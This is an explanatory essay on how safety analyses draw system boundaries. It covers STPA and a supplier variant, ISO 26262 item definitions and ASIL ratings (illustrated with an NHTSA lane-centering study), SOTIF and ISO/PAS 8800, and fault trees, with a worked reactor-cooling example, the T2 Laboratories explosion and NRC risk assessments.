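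Nouri and colleagues compared Leveson and Thomas's handbook with automotive guidance, including SAE J3187, a recommended practice for using STPA on vehicles, and ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise without any malfunction. They found that none explains how to divide an analysis among firms working at different levels of a design. J3187 recognises vehicle, system and subsystem levels, but says fault trees or a design FMEA are preferable for the more detailed ones. Nouri and colleagues object that this would discourage suppliers from using STPA and make it hard to trace a supplier's results back to the carmaker's.

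They also interviewed 14 safety experts, with an average of 15 years in the industry, between January and March 2023. Twelve said carmakers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency with each other, and one said it might be possible only in "open source projects". Twelve said a subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the vehicle function its part will serve. Without that definition, the supplier cannot work out the hazards. Eleven said the supplier has access only to information about its own part, so it cannot draw the whole control structure.

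Nouri and colleagues propose a variant called Sub-STPA, in which a supplier skips losses and hazards and starts from the safety requirements it receives from the level above. The supplier's diagram shows only its own components and a single box for everything they exchange inputs and outputs with. For a camera-based object detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. Of the 14 experts who compared the two methods without seeing their names, 11 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier two levels below the carmaker.

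This is good evidence that the problem is real, at least among experts from the Swedish industry, but it is little evidence of whether the solution finds hazards. The experts gave a preference after seeing a hypothetical example, and nobody ran both methods on a product to compare the results. The researchers' estimate that ordinary STPA would take about four times the effort appears to come from dividing eight boxes by two. They call for a detailed case study.

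Sub-STPA also depends heavily on the requirements passed down to the supplier. Suppose a supplier makes the reactor's water valve, and the plant requires it to open fully within two seconds, which it does. The supplier knows that the valve passes very little water below a certain inlet pressure, but nobody has asked about that, and the supplier doesn't know that a toxic reactor depends on the valve. If the supplier sent its boundary assumptions back with the finished part, it would reduce this danger without revealing the design.

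### Can anyone manage a diagram this wide?

One objection to adding Congress and the water company is that they would make the diagram too large to use. The narrow reactor diagram has six commands, and analysts ask four questions about each, which gives them 24 cells to fill in. The wider diagram has twelve commands and 48 cells. Some cells will be empty, since a command to open a valve has no duration, but others will hold several entries. The number of loss scenarios probably grows faster than the number of cells, because one scenario can involve several controllers.

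Harrington accepts that too much detail makes a control structure hard to understand, but warns that too little hides unsafe interactions. The solution is to use several diagrams at different levels of abstraction, just as a driver's map and a subway map of the same city each leave out most of what the other's users need. Leveson and Thomas take this approach when they begin with one box for the whole flight crew.

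This is a good reply to the worry about size, because a wide boundary need not add much to the diagram. The water company can be one box, with the detail kept for the valves and the computer. But each box hides what happens inside it. In the scenario above, the warning got lost between the plant's office and its control room, and a diagram with a single box for plant management would not show that gap. Analysts have to suspect a problem there before they will split the box into its parts. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to go back and refine the diagram as later steps turn up problems, so a scenario that ends with "management receives the notice" should lead them to ask who in management reads it.

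## How does ISO 26262 separate a vehicle function from its surroundings?

Carmakers divide the safety work on a vehicle by function, so the engineers studying lane centering and those studying the brakes must each state where their study ends. Under ISO 26262, they do this in an item definition, written before they look for hazards. An item may carry out a whole vehicle function or, in the standard's words as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes them, "part of a function at the vehicle level". In both cases, the engineers start from something a driver would notice, such as the car staying in its lane, and then decide which equipment provides it.

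The current rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision, and a third edition is in draft. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the new Part 3 as "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase". On 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5, on hardware, and Part 10, the guideline to the series. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL did not expect publication before 2027.

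### What goes into an item definition

Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, summarise what engineers should do under the 2018 edition. Engineers collect the applicable laws and technical standards, the requirements for the function's quality, performance and availability, and the limits of the actuators, such as a motor's maximum torque. They describe the driving situations that affect the function and how they assume the item will behave in them. They also state the item's boundary and interfaces, and how they have divided the work among the systems involved.

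A blog post, *ISO 26262 Part 3.5*, lists what engineers should consider when they draw the boundary, including what other items need from this one and what this one needs from other items. Applying this to the reactor as an illustration, engineers would have had to write down "enough cooling water from the main" on the first day, while an STPA analyst might not think of the main until the fourth step. But an engineer can write "water supply: available" and move on, so the entry helps only if someone checks it.

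The engineers also record their assumptions about how the item's behaviour affects the vehicle. For example, a lane centering computer can command a steering torque, but how far the car then moves sideways depends on its speed, its tyres and the road surface.

An item can include more than electronics. In the blog's example of antilock braking, the item includes the pedals, hoses, brake pads and master cylinder as well as the control unit. The first item definition also doesn't have to be final. A writer in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International expects the hazard analysis to show that it missed many things, and expects engineers to keep updating it as they learn more about the design.

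### Lane centering as an item

Lane keep assist steers only when the car approaches the edge of its lane, while lane centering steers all the time. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applies the earlier edition of ISO 26262 to a generic lane centering system.

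In the study's generic design, cameras or other sensors detect the lane markings. A control module selects a path within the lane, calculates how far the car has strayed from it, and sends a correction request to the steering system. The table is an illustrative sorting of the study's contents under the headings of an item definition.

| What engineers record | Lane centering |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep the car on a chosen path within its lane |
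| Inside the item | Control module; lane detection sensors; satellite positioning and map data; on/off controls; dashboard display; sensors that monitor the driver; the connections between them |
| What comes in | Speed, rate of turn and other motion data; steering wheel angle and torque; brake pedal and turn signal positions; requests from other vehicle systems |
| What goes out | Requests to the steering, brakes or differential to turn the car |
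| What other items need from it | To carry out their requests for a change of position, and to stand down when they ask |
| Assumed of the steering | It works properly and carries out the requests |
| Assumed of the brakes | They work properly, and their control module supplies the car's speed |
| Assumed of the driver | Depends on the level of automation; in the simplest systems, the driver is watching the road and can take over at once |

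ISO 26262 treats the driver as someone who interacts with the item, but Becker and colleagues included the driver in their analysis. They did so because one of their methods was STPA and the driver gives three of the six commands they examined. The driver accounts for 21 of the 48 unsafe control actions they found, so an analyst who had drawn the boundary around the electronics would have started with 27.

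ISO 26262 does not prescribe an analysis method, so the team used three, including STPA. For a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), they listed 24 functions and applied prompts such as "loss of function" and "incorrect direction" to each. This produced 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. The team found five hazards with the HAZOP and six with STPA. The extra hazard was a car that neither the driver nor the system is steering, which the team folded into a broader hazard, an improper transition of control. They then used a functional FMEA and a second round of STPA to find the causes. The analysis produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

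Becker and colleagues left the steering outside the item and assumed that it works, even though lane centering cannot work without it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that an item's physical system must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, which on a strict reading would include the steering. But the steering also serves the driver, stability control and emergency steering assistance, so it would then belong to several items at once.

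The FMEA also covers nine neighbouring systems outside the boundary, but it lists only one potential fault each for the steering, the brakes and the differential, compared with 20 or more for each sensor. This is reasonable for the steering and brakes, because the Volpe Center studied them in separate reports. It did not study the active differential, which can turn a car by driving one wheel harder than another. Few if any lane centering systems used one at the time, but a carmaker who started to would be relying on a part that the Volpe Center had assumed to be sound and had not examined in these studies. The reactor's water main was similarly assumed to be sound without being examined.

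### How outsiders come back through the risk rating

After listing the hazards, engineers give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards that rate below A are labelled "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality processes are enough. Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, with the same rating. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) gives the example of an airbag that might go off without a crash. The safety goal is to prevent this, and engineers can meet it with two independent accelerometers, each with its own firing circuit, that must agree before the airbag can inflate.

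The rating depends on three things, all of which bring in people or conditions outside the equipment:

- **Severity** is how badly a crash could hurt anyone involved, including people outside the car. It runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries that the victim may not survive).
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
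- **Controllability** is how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Pedestrians can affect both severity and controllability, because "the people involved" includes anyone near the vehicle. The engineers assume the equipment has failed and ask what would happen next, so none of the three factors measures how often it fails.

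The standard has a table for combining the three classes. For classes 1 and above, adding the three numbers reproduces all 36 cells: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

ISO 26262 differs most from STPA in how it treats exposure. STPA assumes the worst-case wind for the reactor's release. An engineer rating the release in the style of ISO 26262 would ask how often the wind blows toward the town, and would lower the rating if it rarely did (the reactor is again only an illustration). But someone then has to supply the frequencies and choose which conditions to count.

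Becker and colleagues built 48 driving situations from four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring and whether pedestrians are present. They followed industry practice in choosing these variables. They rated each hazard across the situations and kept the worst result, as ISO requires. They left out weather and the sharpness of bends, though they note that road geometry heavily affects how fast a car leaves its lane. The ratings therefore don't account for icy roads, which could make a skid harder to control.

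### What a hopeful view of the driver is worth

Suppose lane centering steers too little on a divided highway, at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour, and the car could hit something solid beside the road. Becker and colleagues rate this S3 because people could die, E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation, and C3 if the driver is not paying attention. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the rating is D.

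Suppose a more optimistic team decides that drivers would normally cope, and chooses C2. The sum is then 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and the rating drops to ASIL C, even though the car, the road and the crash are the same as before.

An annex to the 2018 edition sets the boundary between C3 and C2 at 90% of drivers being able to recover. A team that expects 85% of drivers to recover should choose C3, and one that expects 92% can choose C2. A difference that small is hard to measure. If only 86% of drivers could recover, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that all 20 drivers in a test succeeded. To show with 95% confidence that the true figure is above 90%, a team would need to test at least 29 drivers, and all of them would have to recover.

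Part 5 of the 2018 edition sets a target for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal: fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation for ASIL D, and fewer than one in 10 million for ASIL C. In an illustrative fleet of a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, or 400 million hours in all, that means fewer than four such failures a year for D and fewer than forty for C. If the team that chose C overestimated drivers' ability to control the car, it has permitted up to ten times as many failures in cars whose drivers are less able to deal with them than it assumed.

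The Volpe results show an even bigger step. In a Level 2 system, the car controls steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 systems twice, once for designs that keep the driver engaged and once for designs that let the driver's attention wander.

| Hazard | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
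| The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D |
| The system interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Four of the five hazards move by two levels. If severity and exposure stay the same, going from D to B requires changing C3 to C1, "simply controllable". Keeping the driver's eyes on the road therefore lowers the rating as much as turning a fatal crash into one with light or moderate injuries.

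The exception is a system that steers too much, which gets a D even with an attentive driver. The team assumed no limit on how hard the system can turn the wheel. Some designs limit the torque, for instance to around 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower the system. A carmaker could cite such a limit to argue for a lower rating, but the limit would then have to be very reliable.

Becker and colleagues had good reasons to doubt that drivers stay attentive. They cite reports of people misusing Level 2 systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. In one study they cite, distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration, while other studies suggest that attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in 10. For Levels 4 and 5, where the car may have no steering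 wheel, they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 and assumed C3 throughout. That seems right, since nobody may be able to take over.

The ASIL rating can also change when the boundary moves. Becker and colleagues point out that an unwanted swerve may get a lower ASIL as a hazard of the brakes than as a hazard of the steering. The brake engineers assume that the driver can still steer. The steering engineers cannot assume this, though they can assume that the brakes work. Each assumption is sensible by itself, but a hypothetical electrical fault that disabled both systems would make both false. Someone has to analyze the two items together to notice this problem.

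### Parts that come before their vehicle

A chip maker often designs a part without knowing which car will use it, or even whether it will control a brake or a window, so the maker has no item definition to start from. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context", which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as a safety-related element not developed for a specific item.

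The maker has to assume what the part will do, which safety requirements it will have to meet and at what ASIL, and what the rest of the vehicle will provide. It designs the part to fit these assumptions and hands them over with the part. Microchip calls its assumptions about how customers use a chip "assumptions of use", and these must be verified. When a carmaker chooses the part, its engineers compare each assumption with the real item. If an assumption is false, they have to change the item, get the part changed or choose a different part.

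Suppose a supplier develops a lane camera to ASIL B, assuming that an attentive driver will catch its mistakes. A carmaker wants to use it in a car that lets drivers look away, where the Volpe ratings would call for ASIL D. The camera hasn't changed and may work perfectly, but the supplier's evidence doesn't support this use. The carmaker might add a second, sufficiently independent camera, because ISO 26262 lets engineers meet some ASIL D requirements with two elements developed to ASIL B. It would then have to show that nothing, such as a shared power supply or the same software error, could make both cameras fail together.

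Unlike the valve supplier under Sub-STPA, the camera supplier passes on its boundary assumptions with the part. But the carmaker can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down, which won't include anything the supplier never considered, such as the possibility that road salt clouds the lens.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including software errors as well as broken hardware. The standard excludes fire, smoke, electric shock, toxicity and similar hazards unless such a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as intended.

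That second exclusion leaves out a lot in a car that depends on cameras. In low sun, a lane centering system may miss a worn line and follow an old one instead. If every part has met its specification, ISO 26262 does not cover this error. Becker and colleagues therefore leave out perception failures and poor lighting, which they say need additional analysis.

Their own analysis shows how hard it is to keep the two kinds of hazard apart. They assume that Level 1 and Level 2 systems switch themselves off when they detect an inattentive driver, as real products did at the time. STPA identified this as an unsafe control action, because switching off while the driver is looking away may leave nobody steering. In the HAZOP tables in NHTSA's appendices to the study (2018), one function is to deactivate when the driver is not sufficiently engaged, and one of its listed malfunctions is that it "deactivates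 while driver is NOT engaged". The analysts marked this malfunction as hazardous, although it is the function working as designed. They marked failing to deactivate as not hazardous, provided the alerts are correct.

Owners' complaints are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The team found only 12 complaints about lane centering or lane keeping, most commonly that the system was unavailable or did not intervene when needed. Most of the owners who gave a cause described what the team classed as a software error, but an owner can't easily tell whether a camera has failed or just can't detect the lane markings.

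ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers look for weaknesses in the specification, such as an overlooked road layout, and for limits in performance, such as a camera that loses faint markings. For each one, they ask what conditions would trigger it and whether the result could hurt someone. They also run tests to find hazardous situations that the analysis missed, since it can cover only those someone has imagined.

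ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a phone while the car steers. This overlaps with ISO 26262, because the same driver is less able to cope when a sensor breaks. The Volpe team accounted for this driver when it rated controllability. A team working on performance limits would have to consider the same driver again, in a car with no faults.

Nolte and Maurer compare the item definition in ISO 26262 with the opening document in ISO 21448, called "specification and design". The two share much of their content, but the ISO 21448 document needs more technical detail and performance targets for the sensors, controllers and actuators. Engineers must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Nolte and Maurer object that engineers cannot do this properly without analysing what the people affected need, which ISO 21448 does not explicitly require. This gap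 mattered less when the customer was the main stakeholder and a human driver stayed in control. A self-driving car affects the general public, including people who never agreed to share the road with it.

### A boundary around the conditions of use

ISO 21448 adds a different kind of boundary by requiring engineers to give an initial operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they have designed the automation to work. For example, the domain for lane centering might be divided highways with visible markings, at speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour, without snow. A Level 4 car can drive itself only within a domain like this, unlike a Level 5 car, which is supposed to drive itself anywhere.

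An operational design domain helps limit the number of requirements for an automated vehicle, which an item definition cannot do by itself. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* observes that such a vehicle has to deal with roads, weather, animals, other drivers and failing equipment, so the number of requirements "explodes, and may even become infinite". If engineers exclude snow from the domain, they no longer have to show that the car can steer in snow. STPA analysts also have to choose the range of surroundings from which they take the worst case. Writing that range down as an operational design domain lets other people dispute the choice.

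But a car can still meet snow when its domain excludes it. The car, or somebody in it, has to notice that conditions have moved outside the domain, and the car must then reach a safe state. If snow starts to fall halfway through a journey, the driver of a Level 2 car might take over. A Level 4 car may have nobody to hand over to, so its engineers need to design for the edge of the domain and for the minutes after the car leaves it. Similarly, when rating risk, a team can drop streets with pedestrians from its driving situations only if something stops people from using the system there.

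### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

Lane cameras now commonly use machine learning, which fits poorly with both standards. Engineers cannot completely specify what a lane marking looks like, so they train a model on examples. The trained model can give a wrong answer even when the hardware works and the code has no mistakes, and the engineers may not be able to tell which feature of the image caused the error.

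ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles, covering malfunctions and insufficient performance. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component, examine the quality and completeness of its data, and design the surrounding system to limit harm from the component's errors. They also argue from evidence that the component is safe enough. According to UL's post *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), the third edition of ISO 26262 must align with ISO/PAS 8800 and will include guidance on handling training data.

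Training data matters for the boundary because it determines which surroundings the model has learned from. Suppose the operational design domain for the lane camera includes wet roads at night, but very few training images show them. The camera might be unreliable there even if the item definition is correct and the domain is clearly written. Engineers therefore have to compare the data with the domain, condition by condition, and either collect more images or narrow the domain.

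## How do fault trees treat causes outside the system?

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 may assume that a neighbouring system, such as the steering, works properly. Fault tree analysts make similar assumptions, but they often use their trees to calculate a probability, and leaving a cause out of the tree in effect gives that cause a probability of zero.

Analysts trace a fault tree's top event down through intermediate events to basic events, which they don't break down any further. Gates connect the levels, and *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) defines the two main kinds. The output of an AND gate occurs if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. If a set contains only one event, that event can cause the top event by itself. A US Department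 of Energy (DOE) handbook page, *Analysis Procedure* (2004), describes a list of these sets as the "known ways the top event can occur", so the list covers only the ways that analysts have identified.

Analysts calculate the probability of the top event by giving each basic event a probability and combining these through the gates. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) notes that the standard calculation treats the basic events as independent, because the gates are supposed to capture every dependency. The calculation works only if analysts have drawn the dependencies in the tree, including those created by things outside the system, such as a shared water or power supply.

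### What NASA's analysts put in the tree

Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. The result was so low that NASA avoided such calculations until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), which was meant to help the agency catch up, recounts this history. Its lead author, Vesely, also worked on the 1981 handbook.

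In fault tree analysis, analysts should first settle the objective and define the top event by what counts as success. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that at least two pumps fail to do so. The analysts then set the scope by deciding which failures to include, which version of the design and which period to study, what state each component starts in, and which interfaces to model and which to assume are working.

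Analysts typically include interfaces such as power sources and water supplies. If they exclude one, they have to define its state, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend always showing the interface and its assumed state on the tree. The reactor's tree would then show "water main: assumed sound" beside the valves that depend on it. Someone else could later replace the assumption with a model of the main, perhaps one the water company already has.

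The DOE page adds "unallowed events" to the list of things to settle at the start. These are events the analysts agree not to consider, such as a meteorite hitting the reactor.

The handbook's advice on how detailed a tree should be also depends on what the parts share. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts have more often made trees too deep than too shallow. A valve can have over a hundred parts, but analysts can usually stop at the valve. They need to go deeper when they cannot show that two events are independent, for instance because two components share a power supply. An analyst of the reactor could stop at "the valve sticks", but not at "the cooling line fails" if two cooling lines share a pipe.

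Analysts are more likely to find what the parts share if they work backward in small steps. When no water comes out of a faucet, either the faucet is plugged or no water is reaching it. If the faucet is fine, the analyst checks the pipe, then the next valve upstream, and eventually reaches the water company. An analyst who blamed the water company at once would not have considered the plugged faucet.

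### How people and surroundings get in

If a drawbridge attendant gives a command at the wrong time and one leaf of the bridge flips up a few feet, the bridge hasn't failed, because its job is to open on command. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the event a fault, a broader term than failure that includes things happening at the wrong time, and they count the attendant as part of the system. An analyst who drew the system boundary around only the machinery would find nothing wrong with it.

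Vesely and colleagues give another example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two successive amendments, each with a different mounted messenger. None of the messengers failed, and all three arrived, but they arrived in the wrong order, which affected the battle.

Both handbooks divide component faults into three categories:

- In a primary fault, a component fails under conditions it was built to withstand. A pressure tank with a bad weld bursts below its rated pressure.
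- In a secondary fault, the conditions go beyond what the component was built for. The tank bursts above its rated pressure.
- In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because of a bad signal from upstream. The 2002 handbook also includes a component that doesn't operate because it has lost its signal or control power.

To illustrate, a worn seal might cause a primary fault in the reactor's cooling valve, and grit from a repair to the water main might cause a secondary fault. A false temperature reading could lead the computer to close the valve too early, which would be a command fault. To find the last two causes, the analyst has to ask what the water main could carry into the plant and where the computer gets its information.

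With these three categories, an analyst can include an unsafe command even if every component works, as in STPA. But analysts often leave out secondary faults without saying so, because they assume every part will stay within its design conditions. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen many trees that omitted one or more of the categories by accident, and they suggest using all three as a checklist.

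### The reactor's cooling, with and without the main

Suppose the reactor has two cooling valves side by side, and either one can pass enough water. In each batch, each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking shut, and the water main has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running too low to cool the reactor. The second valve and all the figures are illustrative. The top event is "too little cooling water reaches the reactor while it contains catalyst".

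An analyst who assumes that the main is sound would draw this tree:

- **Cooling lost** (AND)
  - Valve A sticks shut
  - Valve B sticks shut
  - *Shown at the edge: water main, assumed sound*

Another analyst includes the main:

- **Cooling lost** (AND)
  - No flow through valve A (OR)
    - Valve A sticks shut
    - The main runs low
  - No flow through valve B (OR)
    - Valve B sticks shut
    - The main runs low (the same event as above)

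The tree without the main has one minimal cut set, both valves sticking. The probability of losing cooling is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one batch in a million.

The other tree has a second minimal cut set, which contains only the main. The two branches are no longer independent, so the analyst cannot just multiply their probabilities. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes how to handle trees that share components by fixing the state of the shared part, working out the rest for each state, and combining the results. Cooling is certain to fail if the main runs low, and otherwise fails only when both valves stick. The probability that cooling fails is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 10⁻⁶, which is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 9,900.

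If the plant runs 100 batches a year, it would be expected to lose cooling about once a century. The tree without the main gives a rate of once in 10,000 years.

Including the main in the tree helps little if the analyst enters its failure as two events. Suppose one branch has "no water at valve A" and the other has "no water at valve B", each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and nobody notices that both mean a dry main. The software would treat the branches as independent and multiply them, giving (1.1 × 10⁻³)², or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is nearly the same as leaving the main out. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a single failure can look like a double one if it has two names, and they advise agreeing on names before drawing the tree.

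### Why another valve hardly helps

In 1981, Vesely and colleagues warned that ignoring events outside the system boundary can make a system seem safer than it is. In their example, events inside the boundary have probabilities of around 10⁻³, and a slightly wider boundary would include events at around 10⁻⁴. Engineers duplicate the components inside, which reduces the probability there to 10⁻⁶. The ignored events still occur at 10⁻⁴ and now dominate, so people believe the system is a hundred times safer than it is.

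The table shows what happens as engineers add more cooling valves to the reactor, with the same illustrative figures.

| Cooling valves | Chance of losing cooling per batch, main assumed sound | Chance with the main included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

With one valve, leaving out the main makes a difference of only about 10%, which an analyst might reasonably accept. The omission becomes serious once the engineers add a second valve. So analysts need to reconsider the boundary whenever a design gets much better, because causes that were once too rare to matter may account for almost all of the remaining risk.

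The third valve makes the calculated result a thousand times better if the analyst has left out the main, but it reduces the actual risk by only about 1%. Vesely and colleagues say that people who calculate this way often get "absurd" probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁸. A number like that means that the system will fail in some way the analysts did not consider, and with a much higher probability. (A proof about an AI system can go wrong similarly if its world model leaves out a cause.)

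A reserve water tank would help far more than a third valve, even if the tank were much less reliable. Suppose the tank fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. The supply then fails only if the main runs low and the tank also fails, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. With two valves, the total chance of losing cooling is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 500,000. A fault tree that omits the main would show no benefit from adding the tank.

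### When the valves fail together

Two valves can also fail together without sharing a pipe, for example because they have the same design flaw or because the same technician installed both incorrectly. Fault tree analysts call these common cause failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that were installed backward, which nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterward. Vibration, moisture or contamination can also disable several components at once.

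Analysts should draw a shared supply of power or water explicitly in the tree, as with the reactor's main. For the remaining common causes, they add an event in which all the similar components fail together, and they estimate its probability from experience. In the handbook's example, the system fails only if three components all fail, and each fails with a probability of 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails is 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three components, that probability is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times higher.

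Applying the same 1% to the reactor's two valves also gives 10⁻⁵. The plant with the reserve tank would then lose cooling in about 1 in 83,000 batches instead of 1 in 500,000. The valves would again be the weak point, and buying the second valve from a different maker might help more than adding a third of the same kind.

Fault trees are less suited to circular causes, because a fault tree cannot include an event among its own causes. When two systems depend on each other's signals, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut the loop and include only the internal failures of the system that sends the signal. This makes the tree solvable, but it can leave out something important. Suppose a fire breaks out at the plant, and the fire brigade draws so much water from the main that the reactor overheats and feeds the fire. An analyst who cut this loop in the same way would leave out how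 the fire and the water shortage make each other worse. An STPA control structure consists of loops and would suit this case better, although it would not give a probability.

### A reactor cooled by city water

On 19 December 2007, a reactor making a gasoline additive exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public working at nearby businesses. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), describes a cooling system much like the one in the worked example, except that it had only one supply valve. City water entered a jacket around the reactor through that valve, boiled, and escaped as steam.

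The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but did not establish which part had failed. It listed several single failures that could have been responsible:

- The supply valve could have closed, or the drain valve opened.
- The compressed air system that moved the valves could have failed.
- Something could have blocked the supply pipe, or mineral scale could have built up.
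- The temperature reading could have been wrong.

In a fault tree for this reactor, each of these would be a single-event minimal cut set. The list omits a drop in the city's water pressure, which could have had the same effect. T2 kept backup water on site, but the process operator could not get it immediately in an emergency. The company's earlier procedures included instructions for a loss of cooling, but the ones in use that day did not.

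An analyst could have found most of these problems with a small fault tree, but only if someone had first chosen the right top event. The CSB identified the root cause as T2's failure to recognise that the reaction could run away. One of the owners had developed the process in a one-litre reactor and reported that the temperature in those tests never exceeded 380°F. When the CSB tested the recipe, a second and much more violent reaction began above 390°F, just beyond the range the owner had reported. The company had some warning before its 175th batch exploded, because its fifth full-scale batch had gone out of control in 2004.

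### Earthquakes, fires and operators

The nuclear industry has worked harder than most to include outside causes in its fault trees. It uses these trees in probabilistic risk assessments, which combine many accident sequences to estimate how often a reactor's core will melt or people will be exposed to radiation. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed five reactors in detail. *Risk at the Center* (Lawrence, 2026), a talk from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that these assessments showed that common cause failures and external events dominate the risk.

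The NRC later asked every plant to look for vulnerabilities to external events. It listed earthquakes, internal fires, high winds, floods, accidents in transport or at nearby facilities, and any hazards specific to the site. A fire inside the plant counts as external because it comes from outside the pumps and valves in the original trees, and it can disable many of them at once.

Analysts can adapt a model of internal failures to external events instead of building a new one for each kind of event. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2006) describes software that Idaho National Laboratory developed with the NRC and that can do this conversion. Much of the logic can stay the same, while the probabilities change. For example, if an earthquake raised the chance of each of two reactor valves sticking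 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the chance of both sticking would be 1 in 100, even if nothing else connected them. The analysts would then multiply this by how often such earthquakes occur, and repeat the calculation for weaker and stronger ones. If the earthquake also broke the water main, the state of the valves would hardly matter.

The NRC has recently finished a much wider study and published a draft summary in May 2026, announced in *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026). "Level 3" means that the analysts follow an accident through to its effects on the public and the environment. The study covers a site with two reactors, including their spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, in every operating mode and for all internal and external hazards. The NRC's previous studies of this kind, completed more than 30 years earlier, left out accidents involving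 several reactors and accidents during shutdown. The commission called for the new study in 2011, and staff released 21 other draft reports along the way, an effort few organisations could afford. A single volume from 2023 summarises the models for internal fires, earthquakes and high winds.

Human error is harder to include in a fault tree than earthquakes. Stamatelatos and colleagues want analysts to model mistakes in testing and maintenance, such as leaving a valve closed after a test, and failures to act during an emergency. If one mistake can disable several components, it must appear as the same event in every branch it affects. For example, a technician at the reactor might close both cooling valves for maintenance and forget to reopen them. That mistake is a minimal cut set by itself, however reliable the valves are.

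Analysts generally leave out errors of commission, in which somebody does something wrong instead of failing to do something necessary, because there is no obvious limit to what a person might do and it is hard to say how likely any of it is. The drawbridge attendant made such an error, so many analysts would not give it a probability, although Stamatelatos and colleagues count the attendant as part of the system.

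### What the probability leaves out

Even the NRC's new study excludes deliberate acts such as terrorism and sabotage, according to a 2022 NRC volume. Their probability would be hard to estimate, since an attacker can look for a combination of failures that the designers thought too unlikely to worry about.

The NRC's guidance on uncertainty distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model, uncertainty about the choice of model, and "completeness uncertainty", which concerns what the model omits. In an earlier NRC draft, completeness uncertainty includes phenomena nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to assess.

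When analysts know they have left out a cause, they can use what the NRC calls a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic estimate that may show the cause is too small to matter. It would not show this for the reactor's main. With two valves, the calculated risk is one in a million, so the main would have to run low in fewer than 1 in 10 million batches to add less than a tenth to it. Nobody can do this calculation for a cause they haven't thought of, so the NRC also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

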